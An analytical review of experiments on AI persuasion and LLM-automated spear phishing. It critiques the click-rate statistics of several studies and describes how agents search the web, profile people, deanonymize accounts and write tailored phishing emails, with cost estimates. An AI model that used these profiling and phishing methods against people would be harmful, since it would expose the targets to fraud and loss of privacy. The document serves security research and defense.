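# Situational context in AI persuasion and manipulation: what the experiments show and what the tests leave out

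## What situational context is and how AI persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The systems used are now mostly large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their uses range from arguing for a tax policy to writing fraudulent emails for criminals. Knowing something about a person ought to help anyone trying to persuade them. Situational context consists of facts about a person's present circumstances, for example that she is travelling this week, is waiting for a delivery, or has fallen out with her landlord. It does not include facts that hardly change from year to year, such as her age or profession.

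It is not clear whether such information makes AI systems more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the findings on personalization (fitting a message to one recipient using information about them) as conflicting, and suggest that some of the conflict comes from researchers meaning different things by the word. This section therefore defines the terms first, then examines what the experiments measure.

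### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Akbulut and colleagues treat persuasion as the widest category, covering any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is the benign part: the persuader offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up under the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion falls outside manipulation because it removes options by force. Nudging is also excluded because it rearranges the options, for example by putting fruit at eye level in a canteen.

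Personal information can serve any of these. An assistant that knows a user's flight is cancelled and argues for taking the train is giving a good reason. A fraudster who knows about the same cancellation and poses as the airline is deceiving the user. The difference is in how the persuader uses the fact, so a study showing that personal facts increase persuasion does not by itself show that they increase manipulation.

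The DeepMind paper also distinguishes two harms. Manipulation causes "process harm" whenever someone attempts it, because the attempt disrespects the target's ability to decide. It causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the result is bad for the target. Most of the numbers in this field measure outcomes, which don't show how the persuader achieved them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy.

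### Four kinds of knowledge about one clerk

Ines, a hypothetical accounts clerk at a building-supplies firm, has just posted an airport photo on her way to a trade conference.

Trait data are stable facts about a person. Ines, for example, is 41, works in accounts, lives in a certain town and votes a certain way. These facts help a persuader choose a subject and a tone. An email about invoices suits her better than one about laboratory equipment, but it would suit every other accounts clerk equally well, and it would have suited her just as well last year.

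Stated attitudes are what a person has said she thinks. Suppose she tells a chatbot that her agreement with a four-day working week is 35 out of 100, because she fears the work would pile up. A persuader who has read this can skip the arguments she already accepts and address that worry. In one version of personalization in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave their models the participant's starting score and written explanation of it. Some other versions added trait data such as age, gender and party.

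The airport photo is situational context. It gives others a reason to message Ines today. For three days she will expect emails about hotels, expenses and schedules, and she will probably read them on her phone between sessions. A fraudster can build a pretext (an invented reason for contacting her) around the trip, while an honest assistant can use the same information to help her. By next month, a message about the conference hotel will look odd, and the photo will only provide trait data, namely that she sometimes goes to conferences.

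Live context is situational context that a system gathers or updates while it is dealing with someone. If Ines replies that her flight is late and she has no time, the system can drop the long argument, wait until evening, or correct a wrong guess about which conference it was. This requires a system that can act repeatedly, usually an agent. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web and sending messages, to reach a goal.

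In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) similarly distinguish static attributes, such as job title and employer, from a target's "evolving social context", which they divide into location, relationships, interests, sentiment and events. These categories do not exactly match the four kinds above, since an interest in jazz, for example, can last a lifetime. Events are the clearest case of situational context. They point out that a birthday message is credible only if a recent post shows that the birthday has just happened or is about to. All the information they use comes from public posts, so it is open-source intelligence (OSINT), the security term for information about a target that anyone can collect from public sources.

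Adding detail to a deceptive message can expose it if the detail is wrong. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked working Americans to judge AI-written fraudulent emails about their own jobs. One participant distrusted an email because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of the participant's job.

### Attitude shift, click rate and the control group

Experiments on political persuasion usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults rate a statement, talk with a language model that tried to persuade them, and rate the statement again. The attitude shift is this group's average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the first group averages 58 and the control group 50, the shift is 8 percentage points.

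Security researchers instead count an action. They send employees harmless imitations of phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that try to get a recipient to open a link or hand over a password. Generic phishing emails go to many people at once, while spear phishing emails are written for one particular recipient. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) defines the click rate as the number of people who clicked divided by the number who were sent the email, so people who never saw the email are counted as having resisted it.

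Clicks are a rough measure in other ways too. Security software often opens links automatically to inspect them, and Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, warn that this registers as a click even though no person clicked. People who do click may also stop before giving away any information. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, report a test on 5,024 employees in which 8.7% clicked the link but only 2.1% entered their login details.

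Both measures need a randomly assigned control group, because rates can change a lot even when the message stays the same. Over several years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the same fake parcel notice three times to one of its own departments, which had about 70 people. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) reports click rates of 28.6%, 12.2% and 7.7%, with no personalization in any of the mailings. If the first mailing had included recipients' names and the last had not, the names could easily have seemed to almost quadruple the click rate. Randomly assigning people to groups tested at the same time removes this problem, because practice, season and news then affect both groups alike.

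The control group also has to suit the question. Comparing people who talked with an AI to people who did not shows whether the AI persuades, but not whether knowing about the person helped. Testing that requires a control group that talks with the same AI when it doesn't have the personal information.

Results from the two measures do not convert into each other, which matters because people do set them side by side. Some invented numbers:

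| Outcome | Without personal information | With it | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement, 0 to 100 | 50 | 54 | 4 | 1.08 |
| Click rate, suspicious staff | 2% | 6% | 4 | 3 |
| Click rate, trusting staff | 40% | 50% | 10 | 1.25 |

The top two rows both show a gain of 4, but the gains measure different things. Among the suspicious staff, four more people in every hundred clicked than would have otherwise. In the attitude experiment, all hundred people may have moved by 4 points, or ten of them by 40, and possibly nobody changed sides. The ratio in the top row is meaningless because it depends on how the statement is worded. If the statement were reversed, the same result would be 50 to 46, a ratio of 0.92. Ratios of click rates are meaningful, but they depend heavily on the starting rate. Clicks cannot triple, for example, where 40% of people already click. The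 trusting staff had a smaller ratio than the suspicious staff but more extra victims.

The survey by Francia and colleagues shows how far apart the figures can land within one study. Their 180 participants judged emails that GPT-4o wrote with four levels of detail, starting with the workplace alone and ending with the person's name, title, duties, a coworker and a shared project. Between the lowest and highest level, average convincingness went from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of answers choosing to open the link from 31.9% to 43.0%. One can report this as 7.7 points, as 11.1 percentage points, or as 1.35 times as many intended clicks. The authors' statistical model, which allows for some people being readier to click than others, gives an odds ratio of 2.29. All of these are correct. (The participants also knew that the emails were fake, so these are clicks they said they would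 make.)

### What people did with context before language models

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005; final version 2007) reports the largest effect of context in this literature. In April 2005, the researchers phished students aged 18 to 24 at Indiana University. They crawled social-network sites for public lists of friends, matched the names to the university's address book, and sent students an email that seemed to come from a friend. The email linked to a site that was visibly not the university's and asked for their university password. A control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address.

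In the control group, 15 of 94 people (16%) entered a valid password. Among those who thought a friend had written to them, 349 of 487 (72%) did, about 4.5 times the control group's rate. Entering a valid password is a stricter measure than clicking.

Both groups received the same wording and saw a connection to the university, but the apparent sender differed. The experiment therefore tested one piece of context, who the target's friends are, and did not test messages written around the target's life. The researchers also picked targets by how much good information they had made public, aiming for typical phishing victims rather than typical students. This selection favoured the attack, so one would not expect a 72% rate everywhere.

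A third group received messages with the wrong context by accident. The plan was to forward a message from a circle of friends, but a coding error sent it to its supposed writer, with someone else's name on it. Even so, 139 of 260 people (53%) gave their passwords. That is well below 72%, though the groups differed in other ways.

Context can also work without research on individual targets, if the premise fits all of them. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grade report, sent by a fictitious colonel. NIST researchers later studied this fit between premise and recipient, which they called "premise alignment".

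Greene and colleagues began to look at context because they couldn't explain their click rates. Across twelve phishing exercises in the department of about 70 people, the rate had ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%. They ran three more in 2016 and asked people afterwards why they had clicked or not. A fake voicemail notice drew 11.6%, an unpaid invoice 20.5% and an order confirmation 9.1%. Many of the explanations involved coincidences. "My phone rang earlier but I wasn't able to pick up in time," wrote one person who clicked on the voicemail. Another opened the invoice after talking the day before to someone new in accounts payable. People whose jobs had nothing to do with invoices tended to notice the strange attachment, and several looked up the sender in the staff directory and found nobody of that name. The cues were the same for everyone, but whether people examined them closely depended on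 whether the email fitted what was happening in their lives at the time.

The sender of these emails knew none of this. The missed call was a coincidence, and a sender with access to situational context would rely less on luck. The study is suggestive at best, though. It kept the department, the workplace and the person running the exercises the same, but the three emails differed in many ways at once and were not assigned at random. The reasons for clicking come from 22 people who already knew they had been caught.

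Steves and colleagues turned the idea into the Phish Scale, which rates how hard an email is to detect. It counts cues in the email itself, such as misspellings or an odd sender address, and rates premise alignment. In the current version by Dawkins and Jacobs, someone who knows the recipients gives each of five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The rater adds the scores for four elements: the email imitates a workplace process, it is relevant to the recipients' work, it fits current situations or events, and it makes people worry about not clicking. The rater then subtracts the score for the fifth, earlier training or warnings. A total of 18 or more counts as strong alignment, 11 to 17 as medium, and 10 or less as weak.

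The scale is meant for groups, but Ines can represent one here. Suppose an email about travel expenses scores 6 for process, 6 for relevance and 4 for worry, and loses 4 for training, for a total of 12. During the conference, the timing element might add 8, which raises the total to 20 and the rating to "strong". Two months later, timing adds nothing, so the same email scores 12 and is rated "medium".

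In the seven exercises of the 2019 paper, the three emails with high alignment had click rates of 20.5% for one and over 40% for the other two, while the other four had rates between 8.7% and 11.6%. But this is limited evidence that the rating predicts clicks, because Steves and colleagues already knew these click rates when they set the boundaries for the cue counts, and they rated alignment by judgement, without a formula. In their two biggest mailings, to about 5,000 staff each, a Valentine's card with low alignment got a higher click rate (11.0%) than a security warning with medium alignment (8.7%), the opposite of the expected order.

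Rozema and Davis ran a better test. They randomly assigned nineteen fake emails among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, and click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard ones. But "hard" meant both few cues and high alignment, so the increase could come from either. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tried 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, and their preliminary survey results suggest no difference in clicking between types of cue. This makes the cues look a little less important, but the study compared cues with one another and did not directly test alignment. To separate the two, a researcher would have to send equally polished emails that differ only in how well they fit the recipient. Language models have made it cheap to write such emails for thousands of people, which was never practical by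 hand.

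## An AI agent that researches a person and writes the email: a study of 101 people

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested such emails on real people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (December 2024). The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, followed in February 2026. The researchers' AI tool looked people up online, wrote each of them a phishing email and sent it. About 54% clicked the link. An email by human experts did equally well, while only 12% clicked on a generic one. The emails differed in several other ways too, so knowing about a person may not explain the whole gap between 12% and 54%.

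### How the tool works

The tool starts with the university and field that participants gave when they signed up. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o then searches Google and opens pages such as personal websites, social media and staff profiles. The agent determines when it has enough information, usually after two to five sources, and compiles a profile of the person's interests, work, publications and colleagues. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the profile, today's date and long instructions on persuasion, and writes the email. Each email contains a link unique to its recipient, so a server can record who clicked. The tool can also use the click records to revise later emails.

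Heiding and colleagues call the result "hyper-personalized", meaning that the sender knows the recipient's latest projects, specific interests and acquaintances, a mix of trait data and situational context. They show an email that the tool wrote to one of the authors. It praised a recent paper on language models and phishing, proposed a research collaboration, and set a deadline of 18 November 2024. The recent paper was the only situational context in the email. The tool did not specifically look for details such as travel plans or deliveries.

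The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers on university campuses and messages to university email groups, offering $5 each. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group got an adapted spam email. Everyone in the expert group got the same email, which the researchers wrote themselves, following two published guides to persuasion. It offered research assistant positions to students of any discipline. The other two groups got emails from the tool, either exactly as it wrote them or after two of the researchers had checked them. These two corrected the research in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, mostly by changing a word or two.

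### Fourteen clicks against three

The table gives the group sizes that fit the published percentages. The last column is a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method), roughly the range of true click rates compatible with the result.

| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
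| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The click rate for the automated emails was 42 percentage points higher than for the control email, with an interval of about 17 to 61, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The size of the advantage is uncertain. The preprint describes the automated emails as 350% better than the control, but if two more people in the control group had clicked, the ratio of click rates would have fallen from 4.7 to 2.8.

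The claim that AI now performs "on par" with human experts is weaker. The two rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference runs from about 26 points in the experts' favour to 26 points in the AI's. The study is too small to show whether the two perform equally or one has a large advantage.

Some participants may never have seen their email. According to Heiding and colleagues, only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, which would mean the true rates among people who read the emails are higher. But we can't simply exclude the other 41, because clicking the link counted as activity, so we would be removing only people who hadn't clicked.

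### What else differed between the emails

The preprint reproduces the control email in full. It begins "Dear Researcher", has a grammatical mistake in its first line, and advertises an eight-week research workshop that costs $320 and starts on 1 February 2024. The expert email gives an application deadline of 15 November 2024. If both emails went out at the same time, the control group was invited to pay for a course that had started nine months earlier.

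People therefore had good reasons, unrelated to personalization, to ignore the control email. It asked for money, had the wrong dates and looked careless, while the other emails offered a position or a collaboration. It also wasn't completely generic, since a research workshop suits university people. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% to click. The 42-point difference combines all these factors with any effect of personalization, and the study provides no way to separate them.

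I would look instead at the expert email, except that the comparison has its own problems.

 

The authors knew only that the email's recipients were students or researchers, yet 54% clicked. In the terms of the Phish Scale, the email had high premise alignment for the whole group. Taken at face value, this result implies that the individual profiles added nothing to an offer that would suit almost anyone at a university.

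A formatting error makes even this uncertain. In 11 of the 24 copies of the shared expert email, the link extended over the remaining 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the correctly formatted version (38%). If the error attracted clicks, for instance by making the link more visible, then the right comparison is 38% for the shared email against 54% for the profiled ones, and the profiles may have helped after all. With only 13 people, the lower rate may also be due to chance. The emails also had different writers, since people wrote the shared one and Claude wrote the profiled ones.

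Participants' explanations suggest that the profiles helped make the emails convincing. About 40% of the answers in the two AI groups named personalization as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. One participant wrote, "The content was specific to me and included relevant information about my research." But participants gave these reasons afterwards, and the researchers sorted the answers together without checking whether independent readers would sort them the same way.

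Even with personal detail, the emails raised suspicion, most often because of the sender's address. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate the 51 emails it had written, it marked all of them as suspicious.

Recruitment may also have favoured the tailored emails. Participants had agreed to receive messages based on their background, so they expected emails that mentioned their research. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the tailored emails fit that expectation better than the others did. An employee who hasn't agreed to receive such messages might find the same email strange.

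Heiding's team had no comparison group that got the same kind of offer from the same model without a profile, and its groups were small. A later field experiment at a university at least had a large enough sample, with 7,741 people.

### What "88% accurate" means

Heiding and colleagues scored each of the tool's profiles from 1 to 3 and report that 88% were accurate, meaning they scored a 3 for correct and sufficient information. Another 8% scored a 2 because they described the right person but included little useful information, and 4% scored a 1 because they described somebody else. Only 51 people received AI-written emails, so 4% is one or two people.

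The people who built the tool judged each profile as a whole. They did not count true and false facts, and they do not report asking participants to check their own profiles. A profile with a plausible but wrong detail could still have scored 3. Participants had also supplied their affiliation and field, which the authors say made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common.

The journal version also compares the 88% with 25% for 2023, which overstates what is known about progress in researching people. The 25% is the share of emails that needed no editing, and there is no profile score for 2023. The comparable share for the newer emails is 71%, which is still a large improvement in the writing.

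### Four cents an email

Each fully automated email cost about 4 cents in fees to the model providers. The researchers did the work by hand for four people, spending about 34 minutes on each person, including 23 minutes of research. Correcting the tool's work took under 3 minutes.

From this they estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They calculate the average income per email by multiplying the click rate, the chance that a click leads to money, and the payoff. They assume a payoff of $136 and, in the middle scenario, a 2.35% chance that a click leads to money, which they take from legitimate marketing. An automated email then brings in an average of $1.72 (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136), and an expert email brings in $1.73.

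So the advantage comes almost entirely from saving time. In the model, an automated email takes one minute and an expert one takes 30, so a fraudster can send 60 an hour instead of two. After subtracting costs and what the fraudster could have earned at the global average wage, the hourly profit is $98.00 for automated emails and $1.20 for expert ones.

But the experts had written one email for their whole group. Half an hour divided among 24 people is 75 seconds each, close to the time allowed for the AI. The savings are large only when the targets have so little in common that each needs a separate email. Heiding and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a shared email would fail with a more varied audience, but they tested only university people. They also estimate that the tool cost $16,120 to build. In the middle scenario, a fraudster would have to target 9,878 people to earn that back.

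### What agents find, and what people say they would click

Kim, Song and colleagues measured the research stage separately in *When LLMs Go Online* (USENIX Security 2025). They gave agents the names of ten leading universities and asked for their computer science professors' names and contact details. A GPT-4o agent that could search the web and open pages named 570 professors correctly. It found email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2%, personal web pages for 77.7% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 612 and did better on web pages but worse on phone numbers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task.

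The abstract calls the 95.9% "precision", which normally means the share of answers that are right. But the agent had five tries at each detail, and the detail counted as correct if any one of them matched. If the tries were independent, an agent that was right 47% of the time would reach 96%. They probably weren't independent, so the rate for a single try may be much higher, but Kim and colleagues do not report it. An attacker with five different answers would still have to work out which one was right.

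In a stricter test, the agent had to find the names of students in 50 professors' research groups. The researchers measured precision and also recall, which is the share of the real names that the agent found. The GPT-4o agent scored 0.99 on both. When it couldn't open web pages, both scores stayed below 0.3, so the agent was reading the names rather than remembering them. However, the answer key came from the groups' own web pages, so a student who had left the group still counted as correct if the page listed them.

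For the email study, Kim and colleagues recruited 60 people, 55% of them academic researchers and the rest professionals elsewhere. The models wrote seven emails for each person, starting from only an email address. Participants read the emails in a survey and said whether they would click, reply, do nothing or move the email to spam. The researchers never sent the emails, so the clicks are stated intentions.

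| Type of email | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Web search | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Web search, asks for a login update | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Web search, sender from another organization | 46.7% | not tested |

The study's best-known figure, 46.7%, is the click rate for the most successful of the seven emails, although the abstract presents it as an increase in the click rate. It is also weak evidence about the effect of personal information, because the email with a 26.7% click rate drew on the same kind of search. The two emails differed in their sender, and the authors suggest that people know their own organization's addresses well and are worse at spotting a false one from elsewhere.

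The first two rows are more useful here because they compare the same model writing to the same people with and without a search, which Heiding's study didn't do. Searching added 5 percentage points for Claude and 10 for GPT-4o, or three and six people out of 60. These numbers are small, and the models had some information even without search, since a work address reveals the employer and often the name. Still, the gains are far smaller than the 42-point gap between Heiding's automated and control emails.

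The research also worked less well outside universities. At most 12.1% of the academics said an email contained nothing accurate about them, compared with up to 40.7% of the other professionals, even for emails that used a search. Heiding's 88% comes from people at universities, whose employers often publish their projects and interests, so we should expect a lower figure for someone like Ines.

For the emails Claude wrote with search, 13.3% of participants said they would click even though they were unsure about the email or thought it was phishing. Perhaps they were curious, which is harmless in a survey, but some of them might have been more careful at work.

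### Newer agents and anonymous accounts

Both studies used models from 2024, and agents have become much better at research since then. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and human checkers confirmed 93% of them. Human experts found only 15 per person in about 18 minutes, all of them correct.

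At 93% accuracy, each profile still contains six or seven false statements. A fraudster who bases a message on one of them may reveal the deception, as with the lesson plans in the survey by Francia and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose researchers as a worst case, because so much information about them is public.

The agent can combine facts that reveal little separately. In one of the study's examples, someone posts an acceptance email for a first paper at a security conference, with their name covered. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers can reveal the person's name.

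*Social-HUMINT* (2026) covers a narrower task, extracting personal information from real users' social media. Its language-model system found 711 of 736 items and added 15 false ones. The system also inferred things users had not stated, which the standard extraction programs in the comparison could not do.

An anonymous account may discuss a job search or an illness that its owner would never mention on a staff page, and a fraudster who can match the account to a name can use those details as context. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers first removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers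 point out that people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

A more realistic case is the set of 125 interviews with scientists that Anthropic published in December 2025 with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues then identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, but they had to judge the matches themselves because they had no answer key.

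Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so the correct identities were known. The five best systems each identified the person behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. On a subset of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. The subset included only interviews that at least one system had already solved, and the people behind the interviews had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, so the 95% is not a general success rate. But both models were tested on the same interviews, so the improvement is real, even if part of it comes from comparing a small model with a stronger one.

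The newer agents' stated confidence is also fairly reliable. For six of the systems, 89% to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence were correct. An attacker could discard the doubtful matches and write only to the people identified with high confidence.

Three of the models in Wen and Li's tests identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Such knowledge helps identify someone, but it is too old to reveal what the person is doing this week, so an agent has to search for that. Chen and colleagues' agent replaces old facts when it finds newer ones, but their accuracy score measures whether a fact is true and concerns the right person, not how recent it is. None of these newer studies sent anyone a message, so they do not show whether the better profiles would lead to more clicks.

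## Personalized phishing emails sent to 7,741 people at a university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that sent test emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, office staff, technicians and working students. It reports that 3.9% clicked on generic emails, 10.0% on emails that language models had personalized automatically, and 24.2% on emails that a researcher had personalized by hand.

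Within one group of employees, automatic personalization increased the click rate about 1.8 times, and the increase nearly disappeared for the people with the longest profiles. The abstract's claim that personalization almost triples the click rate rests on a comparison that mixes two different groups of employees.

### From an email address to a message

Czybik and colleagues imagined an attacker who starts with only a list of work email addresses. Their program searched Google for each address and saved the text of the first five results. One language model picked out the text about the address's owner, and another turned it into a profile with the person's name, interests and institutions. Other models chose a suitable sender from a list of invented people and wrote the email. The invented senders worked in areas such as academic collaboration, conferences and training, so most of the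 emails were of kinds that university staff often receive, such as conference invitations and seminar announcements.

Searching for a work address turns up mainly staff pages and department directories, so the profiles were probably mostly trait data. The same search for Ines might find her job title on her firm's contact page, but not the airport photo.

Czybik and colleagues call their click rate a conservative lower bound, for several reasons. They used only open models that ran on their own hardware and had 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small next to commercial chatbots. The program read five pages per person and skipped sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, which are harder to download. The employees also had regular phishing training, and a week before the first test email they got a message announcing the exercise and telling them to delete anything suspicious. The researchers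 cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

These are good reasons to expect more clicks elsewhere, but we can't infer much from them about the ratio of clicks between personalized and generic emails. A warning may reduce clicks on both kinds, and the study can't show which it reduces more. The university's spam filter also let the test emails through by arrangement, which favoured the attack. This probably mattered little, because the university's filters flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers exposed to them.

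### Who received which email

The search found information about 4,010 of the 7,741 people. It found nothing the program could use about the other 3,731, so they all received a generic email. Half of them, chosen at random, got a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, and the other half got an invitation to a survey about communication within the university. The researchers adapted the notice from a template used in earlier training, and GPT-4o wrote the invitation.

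The researchers first chose 100 people at random from the 4,010 with public information to get handwritten emails. They sorted the remaining 3,910 into thirds by profile length. In each third, they randomly chose 200 people to get a generic email, 100 of each kind. Everyone else got an automatically personalized email.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
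| Generic, by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0% to 4.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3% to 5.1% |
| Personalized automatically | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4% to 11.5% |
| Personalized by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9% to 33.5% |

The table has 10.4% where the paper has 10.0% because the table uses the number of emails delivered in every row. Czybik and colleagues divided the 330 clicks by the number of emails sent, but used the number delivered for the other three rows.

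The groups are large enough that chance can't explain the difference in click rates between generic and automatically personalized emails. The click rate for handwritten emails is much less certain because it is based on 24 clicks, but even the lower end of its interval is well above the rate for automatically personalized emails.

### Where the ratio of 2.74 comes from

Czybik and colleagues also state that personalization yields 2.74 times the click rate of traditional methods. Comparing the averages for automated and generic emails gives only about 2.6. The 2.74 figure requires including the handwritten personalized emails, which brings the personalized total to 354 clicks on 3,276 delivered emails (10.8%), against 144 on 3,653 generic ones (3.9%). Yet the paper presents 2.74 as the gain an attacker could get by spending $120 on automation. BIFOLD, the institute of two of the authors,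 gives 2.4 in its announcement *AI Goes Phishing*, which is the result of dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% for the generic email that a person wrote.

The choice of comparison group matters more than any of this. Everyone who got a personalized email had public information online, while most people who got a generic email did not. The experiment included generic emails for both groups, and their click rates differed:

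- With public information, 32 of 547 people clicked on a generic email (5.9%).
- Without it, 112 of 3,106 did (3.6%).

A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 80 experiments. So people with public information were apparently more willing to click in the first place, or at least more likely to see the email. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers couldn't check beforehand whether an address was still in use. About 17% of the generic emails to people without public information never arrived, compared with 9% of those to people with it, and nobody may have been reading some of the mailboxes that did accept the email.

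The fair comparison is therefore 10.4% against 5.9%, both among people with public information. The gain is 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 6.8), and the ratio is 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5). Including undelivered emails raises the ratio to 1.9. The automated emails had a real effect, but even the top of the ratio's interval is below 2.74.

An attacker targeting the whole university would gain even less from personalization, because nearly half the staff can't be sent a personalized email. At these rates, about 4.8% of people would click if everyone were sent a generic email. Sending personalized emails wherever possible would raise that to about 7.1%, which is about 50% more clicks.

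Even the 1.8 does not isolate the effect of knowing about the recipient. The personalized emails mostly offered academic opportunities, while the generic ones asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey. The password notice also resembled emails from previous training, which staff may have learned to recognize. In two exercises in 2024, similar notices had drawn 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff, so the 4.1% this time was low for the university. About two thousand people got each generic email in identical form, so colleagues could easily warn one another. Like Heiding's study, this one lacks a group that got the same kind of offer without the personal details.

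### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

One might expect a longer profile to produce a more convincing email. Czybik and colleagues found the opposite. They measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, and the third of people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest. The generic emails provide a baseline for each third:

| Profile length | Personalized automatically | Generic, both kinds | Gain in points |
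|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 7.2 |
| 477 to 656 tokens | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 5.4 |
| Over 656 tokens | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 0.9 |

In the right-hand columns, people with the longest profiles clicked on generic emails as often as those with the shortest. This is evidence against the explanation that people with a large public presence are simply more careful with email, although each of those groups had only ten clicks, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, whatever lowered the click rate seems to have affected mainly the personalized emails.

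Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the way the models handled the information. When the search results contained little, the model that wrote the profile mostly repeated them. When they contained more, it paraphrased, dropped details and sometimes speculated, and the email then drifted further from the person's interests. To support this explanation, the researchers measured word overlap between the stages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 60th-percentile similarity between search results and profile was 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium and 0.2 for long ones. They also compared the 15 most frequent words in each profile with those in the email. The two lists had almost nothing in common for 70% of people with long profiles, compared with 65% for short and 62% for medium ones.

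I̶t̶

 is a plausible account, but these measurements don't establish it. Medium profiles were closer to long ones than to short ones in how freely the model had paraphrased, yet people with medium profiles clicked almost as often as those with short ones. The researchers also report that a typical email reused 18% of the words in a short or medium profile and 17% in a long one. That is a tiny difference, and it hides the amount of detail. Eighteen percent of a 400-token profile is 72 tokens, while 17% of a 700-token profile is 119, so the emails based on long profiles may well have contained more personal material.

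Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are probably more often established researchers, who know the conferences in their field and get plenty of real invitations. That experience would help them spot a false invitation but not a false password notice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers did not randomly assign how much information the model received about each person. They could have done so by shortening a random selection of the long profiles before the model wrote the emails.

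Studies that do vary what the attacker knows suggest the opposite. Xu, Singh and Rajivan (2023), in *Personalized persuasion*, had people play attackers and targets in a laboratory simulation. Targets were 2.97 times as vulnerable to attackers who had a lot of information about them as to attackers who had little. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, emails also became more convincing with each level of detail. Participants in that survey had supplied the details themselves, so the model did not have to work out which facts were true or which person they described.

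The Braunschweig result is not evidence that knowing more about someone makes them harder to persuade, but it complicates the paper's advice to limit the information that others can link to an email address. Removing all of that information would prevent this kind of attack, but the data provide no evidence that a professor with a long profile would be safer with a medium-length one.

### About 30 cents a click

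The researchers spent $20 on searches. Processing all 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, which they value at $2 an hour, for a total of about $120, or 3 cents per email. Their introduction gives a different budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each, and they do not explain the difference.

The researchers' handwritten emails took seven minutes each, five for research and two for writing. The table assumes a wage of $20 an hour for this work and a cost of 3 cents per automated email. It leaves out the cost of building the system and sending the emails.

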